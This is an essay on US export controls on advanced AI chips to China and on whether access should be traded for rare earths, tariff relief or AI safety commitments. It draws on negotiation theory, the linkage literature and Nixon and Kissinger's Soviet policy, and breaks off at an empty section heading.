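# Bargaining with AI chips: should access be linked to trade, Taiwan and other diplomatic concessions?

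## What the chip controls do and what it means to link them

The United States restricts the sale to China of advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls, which in their present form date from October 2022. Officials under President Joe Biden said they would not bargain over the controls. Since 2025, President Donald Trump's administration has brought them into negotiations with China over tariffs and rare earths, which are metals needed for magnets, electronics and weapons. China dominates the processing of these metals. Critics and supporters of the change disagree about whether the United States should exchange access to chips for concessions in other fields, exchange it only for commitments on AI safety, or keep it out of negotiations.

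### Why the chips matter and who makes them

Developers need AI chips both to train models and to run them for users. Training a large model involves passing vast quantities of data through thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model, which is called inference, requires chips for every answer. Compute is the processing power available for both stages, but each favours different hardware. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a research note of July 2025, the American company Nvidia gave its H20 chip, made for the Chinese market, much less processing power than its best chips but strong memory. That made the H20 a poor choice for training and a good one for inference.

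The number of chips sold to China matters as well as their quality. Saif Khan, who helped design the Biden administration's controls, told The Wire China, a magazine on China's economy, in September 2025 that selling unlimited quantities of weakened versions of Nvidia's newest chips would amount to cancelling the policy. He said Chinese companies could compensate by buying more chips.

Few companies can produce such chips. Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD design them, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates most of them, and the machines in its factories come from a handful of suppliers in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the United States and a few democratic allies as the sole producers of advanced chips, and saw this as an opportunity for export controls. China has since built up its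 own producer, Huawei, but at a much smaller scale. Rhodium Group reported that US government sources expected Huawei to make about 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025. Others projected 700,000 or more, because they counted parts that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through intermediaries. By July of that year, Nvidia had already shipped over 3.6 million chips of its Blackwell generation alone. Chinese demand for American chips and their value in a negotiation both depend on this gap.

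### How an export licence works

An export control is a rule that forbids selling a product abroad, or to certain buyers, without a government licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the power to make such rules to the President, who exercises it mainly through the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, which defines chips by their technical performance. A company that wants to ship a listed chip to China applies to BIS, which reviews the application with help from other departments, especially Defense. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy that BIS has announced in advance. An applicant should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial", while officials weigh each application on its merits under "case-by-case review".

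Since November 2023 exporters have needed a US licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even when the buyer is a subsidiary in a third country. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Under the foreign direct product rule, the US also claims authority over goods that foreign companies make with American tools or know-how, so a factory in Taiwan may need US permission to supply a customer in China.

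The executive can change these controls quickly. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), a report for Congress, notes that the 2018 Act, unlike earlier export-control laws, has no expiry date. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary procedures for public comment and court review. The President must give two congressional committees advance notice of changes to the regulations, with reasons, but does not need their consent.

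BIS sometimes changes the controls without writing a rule. In April 2025 it restricted the H20 by sending Nvidia a letter, and three months later it had still not published a regulation. In May 2025 it announced in a press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips that the Biden administration had issued in its last days. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was itself a rule, so Commerce had to submit it to Congress, which has special procedures for striking rules down. BIS formally withdrew most of the scheme only in November 2026, eighteen months after it had stopped applying it. A President can therefore offer chips at short notice, and that President or the next can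 withdraw the offer just as quickly.

### The controls of 2022 to 2025 and the refusal to bargain

The first Trump administration used export rules against individual Chinese companies. In 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but found that suppliers could avoid the restriction by shipping from outside the United States. In 2020 it closed that loophole with the foreign direct product rule. The Biden administration then applied the same legal tools to a whole technology. In August 2022 it privately told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell its two leading AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. On 7 October BIS published rules covering advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Japan and the Netherlands, home to the most important foreign equipment makers, agreed in January 2023 to adopt similar controls.

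Taiwan had some influence on the timing of the controls. One of more than two dozen current and former officials interviewed by The Wire China recalled that China's military exercises around the island in August 2022 created an "enabling environment" for them. The same official denied that the controls were a response to the exercises, and the policy had been in preparation since early in Biden's term.

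Nvidia adapted by designing two chips that fell just under the limits, the A800 and H800. BIS banned those in October 2023, after officials had argued for months over where to draw the new line. By one account, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly equal to the A800, but the other departments and the White House overruled it. Nvidia then brought out the H20. BIS restricted the fast memory that AI chips depend on in December 2024 and issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. The Wire China put China's share of Nvidia's revenue at 21 per cent in 2022 and 13 per cent in 2024, though sales there almost tripled because the company was growing so fast.

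Throughout these years, officials insisted that none of the controls was negotiable. When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited Beijing in August 2023, Chinese leaders asked her to relax them. She replied, "We don't negotiate on matters of national security" (McDonald, *Gina Raimondo's double message to China*, 2023). Before the trip, four Republicans in Congress had written to her to oppose even a working group in which the two governments would discuss the controls. They wrote that the policy "should not be up for negotiation, period" (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on Chinese Working Group and Tougher Export Controls*, 2023).

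Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser and the main backer of the controls, told The Wire China in September 2025, in almost the same words, that strong controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them "should not be up for negotiation". By then Sullivan had left office and was responding to a new administration that had begun to trade them, but Raimondo's refusal shows that Biden's negotiators held to the doctrine at the time. The doctrine also helped them answer a Chinese complaint, which they could plausibly do only while Washington traded no controls away. Matt Axelrod, who ran enforcement at BIS under Biden, told the magazine that China had long accused the United States of using export controls for economic leverage and that Washington had consistently denied it.

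Since 2025 BIS has both loosened and tightened the controls. In January 2026 it moved exports of Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H20, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). In November 2026 it began to require licences for shipments to five more countries and for chips bound for data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of compute (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

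### What the controls are for

Whether bargaining over the chip controls makes sense depends on their purpose, and officials have given more than one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the press release for the October rules, gave a mainly military reason. It stated that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning and to commit human rights abuses. On this view, a chip in a weapons laboratory does the same damage whatever trade concessions Beijing made to get it, so a tariff cut or a grain order cannot make the sale acceptable. Only a concession that reduced the military danger could make it acceptable.

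Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told The Wire China that the Chinese military would get the AI it wanted with or without the H20, and that the controls were really about economic competition. If he is right, the United States would lose little militarily by trading access to the chips for concessions. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* argues, by contrast, that China has deliberately broken down the barriers between its civilian and defence industries, so Washington cannot slow one without slowing the other.

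Keeping a lead in AI is a different aim. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech given three weeks before the October rules, Sullivan dropped the older "sliding scale" approach, under which the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most fundamental technologies, including advanced chips. BIS tied the October rules to that phrase in a public briefing, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

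In principle, Washington could trade away part of its lead, and under the sliding scale it could sell older chips in return for concessions. Sullivan's standard leaves no room for such a trade, since every sale that helps Chinese developers shortens the lead. Trump's officials have moved back towards the sliding scale and added their own argument. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 sales as a way to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology and to deny Huawei its home market. By that reasoning, the sales benefit the United States even without a Chinese concession, but Beijing also has little reason to offer one. Rhodium Group doubted that a government bent on self-reliance would accept the dependence at all.

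When BIS explained the chip controls in October 2022, it did not mention using them as leverage for limits on dangerous AI. Sullivan's speech came closest. He praised the controls on Russia as a "strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries, but that is different from offering to relax controls in exchange for a promise. The case for using chips this way is that training a powerful model requires compute, so a government that controls the supply of chips can offer access in return for commitments on how the other side trains, tests and releases its models. This works only if Washington is willing to relax the controls at some point, because Beijing has no reason to make concessions if it expects the ban to be permanent. It also works less well if Washington has already traded access for something else. Someone with this aim would therefore offer access only in exchange for limits on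 dangerous AI.

### Linkage and compartmentalisation

Issue linkage means making agreement or conduct on one issue depend on another. The United States would be linking chips to Taiwan, for instance, if it told Beijing that licences for the H200 depended on China making fewer military flights near the island.

Tactical linkage ties together substantively unrelated issues solely to gain leverage. In May 2025 the United States restricted exports of chip-design software in retaliation for China's suspension of rare-earth exports. It lifted the restriction in July, after China agreed to resume some sales, although the software was no less dangerous than it had been in May.

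Substantive linkage joins issues because what happens in one affects the other. For example, the United States could license chips to a Chinese AI company on condition that outside experts could test the models it trained on them. That condition would bear directly on a risk the sale creates. In practice, the line between substantive and tactical linkage is blurred. Trading chips for rare-earth magnets is tactical because the magnets do nothing to make a chip in China less dangerous, but the trade still affects national security, since American manufacturers need rare earths for cars, chips and weapons.

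Compartmentalisation, the opposite practice, means deliberately keeping talks on one issue apart from disputes on others. Raimondo's visit to Beijing is an example. On the same day that she told reporters she had refused to relax the controls, she reported "good discussions" with the Chinese about guardrails for AI, and she did not make either subject depend on the other.

### Three positions

Supporters of unrestricted linkage would trade chip access for whatever China has that the United States most wants. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to this position when he called the lifting of chip restrictions "all part of a mosaic" in the talks with Beijing, as quoted in The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table* (2025). The position is reasonable if the controls delay China only a little, or if a steady supply of magnets is worth more than the delay. It also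 assumes that Beijing will keep its side of the deal once it has the chips.

Others would trade chips only for AI safety commitments. They agree that access to chips provides leverage, but they want to use it only to reduce the danger that the chips help create. This approach requires commitments that outsiders can check and a Chinese government that wants American chips badly enough to accept them.

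Under the older doctrine, the United States does not trade the controls at all. Defenders of this position can use two reasons for caution given in Just Security. Once Washington has negotiated over one control, Chinese negotiators will press it to relax others. Allies will also hesitate to copy American restrictions, at a cost to their own companies, if Washington may later bargain them away. By refusing to trade the controls, however, the United States gives up whatever China would have offered in return.

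Just Security itself recommends something less strict. It wants Washington to declare which controls are "foundational", meaning central to long-term security and closed to negotiation. Washington would then bargain only with "transactional" controls, which it imposed for leverage, or with old restrictions on goods that China can already get elsewhere. The two categories are hard to keep apart. Rhodium Group counts the controls on chipmaking equipment as foundational and those on design software as transactional, but it could not classify the H20. In June 2025, Bessent told the Senate that the US would not trade chips for rare earths. In July, after the administration agreed to let the H20 be sold again, officials said for the first time that they had always meant the ban as a bargaining chip.

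## How joining two issues can create a deal and hold it together

Two governments can both gain by trading concessions that neither would make for nothing. Economists explain ordinary commerce this way, and Tollison and Willett (1979) applied the idea to diplomacy in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*. They saw most of the well-known linkage proposals of their day as attempts by countries to use bargaining power from one field in others. President Richard Nixon's administration, for instance, had pressed Japan to limit its textile exports by tying the matter to the return of Okinawa, a Japanese prefecture that American forces occupied. Tollison and Willett argued that linkage can also produce agreements that would fail if governments negotiated each issue separately, because the combined package leaves both sides better off.

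### Adding up the gains

A government has reason to accept a package if its gains and losses across all the issues add up to more than its no-deal outcome, which is what it gets if the talks fail. In an invented example, the no-deal outcome is zero for both countries. Allowing chip sales to China is a loss of 4 for the United States, because the chips help a rival's military and AI companies, and a gain of 6 for China. A steady supply of Chinese rare earths is a gain of 6 for the United States and a loss of 3 for China, because Beijing gives up a means of pressure. Each country has its own scale, so an American 6 need not equal a Chinese 6.

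| Issue | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI chips | −4 | +6 |
| Supply of rare earths | +6 | −3 |
| Both together | +2 | +3 |
| Looser limits on Chinese investment in the US | −5 | +2 |
| All three together | −3 | +5 |

Washington will not sell the chips, and Beijing will not guarantee the rare earths, without getting something in return. Both have reason to sign a deal that exchanges the two concessions, because each values what it receives more than what it gives up. The exchange leaves the United States 2 units better off and China 3 units better off.

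Now suppose that China also asks the United States to loosen its limits on Chinese investment. Loosening them would lower the American total by 5, to −3, and raise China's by 2, to 5. A Chinese negotiator who looked only at China's total would think the request improved the deal, but the United States would reject the larger package. It would still sign the smaller one if China dropped the request.

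In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) examined the effects of adding issues across a range of international cases. Adding an issue can create or enlarge the "zone of possible agreement", his term for the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. It can also shrink or destroy this zone, or merely let the stronger side take more. He warned that larger packages bring complications, such as unforeseen links between issues and the need for more information. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that Tollison and Willett also stressed the higher cost of negotiating several issues at once.

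The result in this example depends on the United States putting the cost of chip sales at 4. People who agree with Dean Ball that the controls are mainly about economic competition may choose a lower figure and find the exchange easy to accept. Under Jake Sullivan's standard that the country must keep as large a lead as possible, the cost might be 7, and the same package would leave the United States 1 worse off. Negotiators can only estimate this figure, and if they set it too low, they could sign a deal that harms their country while believing it gained.

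The United States could use China's need for American chips just to get a better price for them, so that need does not by itself give Washington influence over other issues. Asking for a political concession makes sense only if the concession is worth more to Washington than the money it gives up, and if China would rather make the concession than pay.

The arithmetic works for any two issues, even if they are unrelated. Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, focused instead on how governments come to see issues as connected. In his account, new knowledge changes what governments want, and they then redefine the issues and link them differently. For example, because powerful AI models depend on compute, an official can treat chip sales and the safety of AI models as parts of one problem.

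Haas was sceptical of packages that lack such a basis. He thought the United Nations talks on the law of the sea had joined their subjects prematurely, because these were "united only by the fact that they are situated on or under the water". The blog post *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011) calls this passage "really wrong". The criticism is reasonable, because a rule on how far a coastal state's authority extends affects shipping, fishing and drilling at once. Parties often dispute whether two issues belong together, and their interests influence their answers.

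### Exchange and extortion

The rule compares a package with the no-deal outcome, and a government can change that outcome before talks begin. Suppose Chinese companies already sell rare earths at a profit, in a trade that needs no agreement and is worth 1 to China and 6 to the United States. Beijing then suspends the trade and offers to resume it in return for chips. Without a deal, the United States is now 6 worse off than before the suspension. If it sells the chips, it loses only 4, so it accepts. This bargain passes the same test as the exchange in the table, because both governments prefer it to no deal. But compared with before the suspension, the United States has lost 4 and China has gained 6.

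Oye (1992), in *Economic Discrimination and Political Exchange*, a book on trade bargaining in the 1930s and 1980s, distinguishes exchange from extortion by what a government would do if it got nothing in return. In an exchange, it offers to give up something it would otherwise do in its own interest. In extortion, it threatens to do something it has no interest in doing, and asks for something in return for not doing it. The suspension in the example is extortion, because China loses 1 in sales and would do it only to get the chips.

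Trading away an American chip control can be an exchange or extortion, depending on why the control was imposed. If the United States restricts a chip because it is dangerous in Chinese hands, and later accepts the danger in return for large enough concessions, it is making an exchange. If it imposes the restriction in order to trade its removal for concessions, Beijing can fairly call that extortion. In July 2025, US officials said they had always meant the H20 ban as a bargaining chip, which weakened the American case, whatever the original motive had been.

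An extortionist has to be ready to hurt itself to carry out its threat, so the other side may doubt the threat and refuse to concede. A government that does concede gives its opponent a reason to create another grievance and demand something for removing it. An exchange carries less of this risk, because the side that made the offer has given up something it wanted to keep.

Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, used simple games in which two states each choose between two actions to make a similar division. He distinguished coerced, threat-induced and mutual linkage. Only mutual linkage closely resembles the trade Tollison and Willett had in mind.

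### Losses to parties who are not at the table

Suppose that exchanging chips for rare earths would also leave Taiwan worse off by 10, because a better-equipped Chinese military would be a greater danger to the island. The American total is still 2 and the Chinese total 3, so both governments still sign. Taiwan's loss affects the deal only to the extent that one of the negotiators cares about it. If Washington counted 3 of the 10 as its own loss, the American total would fall to −1 and the deal would fail. Losses to allies that have restricted their own companies' sales to match American controls, and to anyone whom a dangerous AI model might harm, also matter to the deal only to the extent that a negotiator cares about them.

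Bringing the absent party into the talks does not always help. Sebenius found that adding a party, like adding an issue, can create or remove room for agreement. Conconi and Perroni, in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001), modelled a rule requiring countries to settle trade and cross-border pollution together, when they might otherwise have made separate agreements with different partners. In their model, the rule made cooperation among many countries easier in some cases, harder in others, and sometimes made no difference.

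A linked deal can hurt some people inside the countries that sign it. In *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, Limão (2002) found that agreements linking tariffs to environmental taxes can raise a country's total welfare while leaving its consumers with higher prices. Those consumers may vote against the agreement unless the government can compensate them. Likewise, a total of +2 for the United States can include a large gain for carmakers and a loss for a defence agency facing better-armed opponents.

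### What keeps the parties to their promises

No court can force the United States or China to keep its side of a deal after signing. As *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* describes, whichever side delivers first in a staged exchange risks being exploited. In a trade of chips for rare earths, the United States bears more of that risk, because chips stay in China once Nvidia has shipped them, while Beijing can stop magnet exports at any time.

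Such a deal can still hold if the parties expect to keep dealing with each other. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, developed this theory for companies that compete in several markets and collude to keep prices high. These companies cannot go to court to enforce a price-fixing pact, so each must find it worthwhile to keep the pact. Limão and others later applied the reasoning to governments.

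Let b be what a government gains from cooperation in each period, compared with a breakdown, and let g be the extra gain it can make once by cheating. If the other side responds by ending cooperation for good, the cheating government loses b in every later period. It cares less about a loss the further off it lies, so it multiplies the loss by a weight δ, a number between 0 and 1, for each period of delay. Its total loss is bδ + bδ² + bδ³ and so on, which adds up to b·δ/(1 − δ). The promise therefore holds if

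g ≤ b·δ/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.5 the fraction equals 1, so a promise holds if the gain from cheating is no larger than the value of one period's cooperation. With δ = 0.8 the fraction equals 4, so the promise holds even if the gain is up to four times that value. Limão includes in δ the probability that the dealings will continue, so an election that might bring in a president hostile to the deal weakens it in the same way as impatience does.

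Linkage changes the calculation because each side can respond to cheating on one issue by ending cooperation on both. Suppose Beijing makes two promises. On issue A, it promises not to pass American chips to its military, and Washington keeps licensing the chips. Beijing's temptation to cheat is strong (g = 5), and the licences are worth 3 to China in each period. On issue B, Beijing promises to keep rare earths flowing, and Washington keeps tariffs low. Beijing's temptation to cheat is weak (g = 2), and the low tariffs are worth 5 to China in each period.

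| Promise, with δ = 0.5 | Gain from cheating (g) | Value of cooperation (b) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 5 | 3 | Fails |
| B alone | 2 | 5 | Holds |
| A and B linked | 7 | 8 | Holds |
| B alone, with b cut to 3 | 2 | 3 | Holds |
| A and B linked, with b on B cut to 3 | 7 | 6 | Fails |

Beijing would break the promise about military use if that promise stood alone. When Washington links it to the tariffs, Beijing would also lose the low tariffs by breaking it, and the threat of that loss is enough to make Beijing keep both promises. The companies in Bernheim and Whinston's model do the same when the penalties behind a pact in one market are stronger than it needs, and they use the excess to support a weak pact in another.

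In the last two rows, China has found other customers for its exports, so low tariffs are worth only 3 to it. It would still keep the rare-earth promise if that promise stood alone, but under linkage it breaks both. A single breach would end cooperation on both issues, so if China cheats at all, it does best to cheat on both, and the combined gain exceeds what it would lose.

The weight on the future, δ, matters just as much. With the original values, the linked pair holds if δ is at least 0.47. Alone, the promise about military use needs a δ of at least 0.63, while the rare-earth promise needs only 0.29. Linking therefore helps when δ is between 0.47 and 0.63, but when δ is between 0.29 and 0.47, it destroys the rare-earth promise, which would have held alone. Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021), in *Multigame contact and cooperation*, showed that such a harmful range exists in general,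 and remarked that readers of the earlier literature could easily miss it.

This is consistent with Limão's proof that linkage never reduces the cooperation available to two governments, because his governments can give up on a promise that is too tempting to break and cooperate only on the other. Linkage does harm when negotiators insist on including the weak promise. The condition must also hold for each government separately, so Washington's temptations need the same check, with its own g and b.

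### When linkage adds strength and when it only moves it

The example treats cooperation as all or nothing. In practice, governments choose how far to cooperate, for instance how low to set a tariff, and they tend to go as far as they can trust each other to go. Limão showed that linking unrelated issues then strengthens cooperation on one at the expense of the other. If tariff promises are easier to enforce than environmental ones, a linked agreement brings better environmental protection but higher tariffs, an effect he called a reallocation of enforcement. For chips, this suggests that Washington could use the tariff truce to get better compliance on military use only by accepting a weaker truce, though that may be worthwhile.

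Linking two issues can strengthen enforcement when cheating on one makes cheating on the other less rewarding. In Limão's model, a government that raises its tariff on cars gains less from also cutting its environmental tax on car production, so it gains less from breaking both promises than the sum of the two separate gains. If this applied to the pair that collapsed in the table, and breaking both promises brought 5.5 instead of 7, the pair would hold, because the loss from a breakdown is 6. Limão found that this condition is hard to meet even for trade and the environment, because it requires pollution that crosses borders, governments that care enough about it, and no powerful lobby of companies competing with imports.

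Spagnolo, in *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, reached a similar result for issues that governments regard as substitutes, meaning that a gain on one makes them less eager for a gain on the other. But he found that linkage weakens enforcement when the issues reinforce each other, in which case governments may do better to delegate them to separate agencies with their own aims. Lohmann (1997), in *Linkage Politics*, extended the idea to deals that tie a government's promises at home to its promises abroad. A breach at home can then cause cooperation abroad to collapse, and she also identified conditions under which governments do better not to link the two.

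These results complicate the case for substantive linkage, such as exchanging chips for AI safety commitments, because a real connection between two issues does not guarantee a stronger agreement. Suppose that Beijing promises to report large training runs and not to divert licensed chips to military laboratories. Diverted chips are more useful if nobody learns what they are training, so Beijing would gain more from breaking both promises together than the sum of what it would gain from breaking each alone. The linked agreement would therefore be weaker than the two promises suggest when considered separately. A safety commitment might still be worth having, but negotiators cannot assume that it will enforce itself because it is related to chips.

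### False alarms

The argument so far assumes that each side knows whether the other cheated. But military use of a chip is hard to observe, and officials may suspect a breach that never happened. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, illustrated the danger with two agreements that each have a one-in-four chance of a false alarm. If the parties keep the agreements separate, both survive with probability 9/16, one survives with probability 6/16, and both fail with probability 1/16. If they link the agreements so that an alarm in one ends both, both still survive with probability 9/16, but both fail with probability 7/16. The parties can no longer quarrel over one issue and carry on with the other.

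Thomas admitted that these strategies were too simple and looked for better ones. In his model, companies gain from linkage by responding more mildly when something goes wrong in one market and more harshly when something goes wrong in both. A government could likewise suspend a whole package only after signs of cheating on more than one issue.

He also found limits to this method. If one market is fully transparent and the other is not, linking them may add nothing. Companies that cooperate never see trouble in the transparent market, so a harsher response reserved for trouble in both markets is never triggered and does not discourage cheating in the hidden one. Tariffs are public and chip diversion is secret, so linking them may work less well than the arithmetic in the example of issues A and B implies. If the hidden market produces many false alarms, linkage can also unsettle the transparent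 one. Thomas wrote about companies with uncertain sales, so the parallel is loose, but American negotiators would also struggle to tell bad luck from cheating.

Montez and colleagues tested linkage in a lab experiment with 436 students. Each student played two repeated games at the same time, choosing to cooperate or defect in each. If both players cooperated, each earned 135 points a round, and if both defected, each earned 60. If only one defected, the defector earned 216 points in the "hard" game or 144 in the "easy" game, and the cooperator earned 45. Some students had the same partner in both games, so they could punish defection in one by defecting in the other. The rest had a different partner in each game. After three guaranteed rounds, a computer continued the games with a probability of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the group. This probability corresponds to δ.

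At a probability of 0.5, the theory predicts that players can sustain cooperation in the hard game only if they have the same partner in both games. The researchers found no such advantage, and having a single partner did not raise average cooperation at any of the three probabilities. But the students did link the games. At 0.5, students who had cooperated in both games and met defection in only one then defected in both 25 per cent of the time with a single partner, against 15 per cent with two. They also forgave the defection more often with a single partner. Linkage made full cooperation more common and cooperation in only one game rarer, and the two effects cancelled out on average.

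The team ran a second experiment with 128 new students, who played the hard game first in each round and saw its result before playing the easy one. Players could now punish a defector within the same round, which in theory makes linkage much more effective. Average cooperation still did not rise. Students playing for small sums are a poor stand-in for governments with intelligence services and years to negotiate. But the theory's advice is hard to follow even when the rules and pay-offs are shown on a screen, and governments have much less information.

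### Evidence from alliances and farm trade

Few researchers have measured linkage in real negotiations, partly because failed talks often leave no record. For *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) searched diplomatic histories for European alliance talks that had collapsed and combined them with a database of the alliances that states had formed. This gave him 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945, of which 181 ended in agreement. He counted an offer of trade cooperation as linkage, because states usually negotiate trade agreements and alliances separately.

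To estimate the effect of such offers, Poast matched negotiations that included one with similar negotiations that did not, accounting for factors such as military strength and the number of states involved. From 1860 to 1945, an offer of trade raised the probability of an agreement by 36 percentage points. The effect was at most 23 points when he allowed for the possibility that the histories left out some offers made in talks that failed. From 1815 to 1859, before free-trade treaties were common in Europe, an offer of trade lowered the probability by 51 points, though he had few cases and urged great caution. The contrast is consistent with the arithmetic, since adding an issue helps only if the other side wants what it contains.

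These estimates rest on very few offers. Poast found 20 offers of economic linkage in the 308 negotiations. Twelve of them were offers of trade, and some of those date from before 1860. Governments may also have offered trade mostly when an alliance was already likely, and matching can correct only for differences that the researcher has measured. Poast took the rarity of the offers as a sign that linkage is a burden on governments, because trade concessions can be unpopular at home and officials must make sure their country complies with them.

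In *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (2013), he also asked whether linkage helps an agreement last. He looked at buffer states, which lie between two rivals and are especially exposed to invasion. Their allies have good reason to abandon them, so their treaties are a hard test. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than those with other alliances or none, and their allies broke the terms opportunistically less often. This agrees with the theory that a second issue gives a partner more to lose. But these were agreements between allies, so the trade concessions did not arm an enemy. The chips that Washington might offer Beijing would strengthen the country it is trying to restrain, so Beijing's main benefit from the package would also be its main drawback for Washington.

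Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over agriculture, where farmers lobbied strongly against imports and governments have found it very hard to open markets. When negotiators joined agriculture to industrial goods, exporters of those goods also stood to lose if the talks failed, so they had a reason to press for agreement. Her statistical analysis found that talks with stronger links between the two produced more liberalisation. She argued that international institutions made the linkage believable because governments had committed to settling the issues together.

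Davis inferred linkage from the institutional setting of the talks instead of recording individual offers, so her results do not separate the effect of linkage from that of the institutions. The United States and China have no comparable forum that binds chips, rare earths and tariffs together. The negotiators she studied were also exchanging one kind of market access for another, and no government regarded the other side's imports as a military threat. Neither she nor Poast examined a bargain in which a government sells a military rival a technology it considers dangerous, or one in which a government imposes a restriction and then offers to remove it. Negotiators also cannot learn from these studies how quickly a concession loses its value, which matters because Chinese chipmakers are working to make American chips unnecessary.

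## What Nixon and Kissinger tried with the Soviet Union

When Richard Nixon became President in January 1969, the Soviet Union was pressing for negotiations on long-range nuclear missiles and on defences against them. The two governments had planned to open these Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) the previous September, but President Lyndon Johnson postponed them after Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, thought they could use Moscow's interest in the talks to get Soviet help in ending the war in Vietnam and calming the Middle East, and to avoid trouble in Berlin. In return they could offer SALT and, later, trade.

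### The design of 1969

Nixon set out the idea of linking issues in identical letters to his Secretary of State, William Rogers, and Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, on 4 February 1969. The letter to Rogers appears in the State Department's volume of documents *Soviet Union, January 1969–October 1970*. Nixon wrote that Johnson's administration had sought agreement wherever the two countries shared an interest and had tried to keep those agreements separate from their conflicts. He accepted this approach for practical matters such as scientific exchanges. On major issues, he thought that cooperation in one place could not last long alongside confrontation in another, and he wanted Soviet leaders to understand that they could not profit from both.

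His example was SALT, whose date would depend partly on progress in the Middle East and in the Paris negotiations on Vietnam, even if that meant waiting longer than the technical preparations required. The United States would publicly keep open the possibility of holding no talks.

Kissinger gave his reason in memoirs excerpted in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*. Without some restraint on the wider rivalry, he wrote, arms control might become "a safety valve for Soviet expansionism". Each time Moscow made an aggressive move, people would argue that the new tension made arms talks more urgent, so Moscow would face no penalty. Nixon's letter contained two examples. Disarmament talks had begun within nine months of the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956. And in August 1968 Johnson had quickly agreed to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, thinking he was coming to set a summit date, when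 Dobrynin was coming to tell him about the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

Time reported that Kissinger described linkage as Soviet restraint abroad in return for trade arrangements or exchanges of technology. Those inducements are closer to an offer of AI chips than SALT was, but the arms talks were the main inducement in 1969. At a National Security Council meeting on 25 January that year, Nixon called them "certainly the carrot".

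### Linkage as a threat and as an observation

Nixon and Kissinger used the word "linkage" for two different ideas. The first was an observation that political events affect each other, whatever a President intends. On 17 February, Nixon told Dobrynin that he wanted the Senate to approve the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, but that the invasion of Czechoslovakia had hurt its chances and a crisis in Berlin would do the same.

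The second idea was a threat, or at least a condition. On 2 January, before Nixon took office, Kissinger told Boris Sedov, a Soviet intelligence officer posted as a diplomat, that the new administration wanted more progress in Vietnam and the Middle East before it committed to arms talks. Here Washington would be withholding something it was free to give.

Linkage used as a threat, unlike linkage as an observation, works only if the other side believes it. Moscow was more willing to accept the observation than the threat. Dobrynin told Nixon that he generally agreed that progress in one area was bound to affect progress in others. But a Soviet diplomat, Yuri Tcherniakov, had already warned a Nixon aide that his government was very sensitive to any hint of "blackmail" by linking subjects. He said that Dobrynin had once reported such an approach by a Johnson official and received so harsh a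 response from the Kremlin that he stopped reporting the others. The Soviet leaders offered instead to discuss several subjects at once, on an equal footing.

Officials who prepared a paper on relations with Moscow for the National Security Council, dated 18 February, described three forms that linkage could take:

- The United States could refuse arms talks only after a major act of aggression, as Johnson had done.
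- It could move the arms talks forward in parallel with talks on Vietnam and the Middle East, and sign agreements only if Soviet behaviour elsewhere was reasonably cooperative.
- It could insist on settling the political disputes first.

The first option is little more than the observation turned into a rule. The third is a plain condition that would have let Moscow, Hanoi or any Arab government prevent SALT by refusing to settle. Nixon's public position was nearest to the second, but he moved between the three. When Dobrynin asked him on 17 February what the link meant, he replied that arms talks could start before political settlements were reached. Kissinger seems to have seen the link as more than an observation. He wrote to Nixon the next day that, since the Soviets had offered to move on a whole range of subjects, "we have the 'linkage.' Our problem is how to play it."

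### The delay in opening SALT

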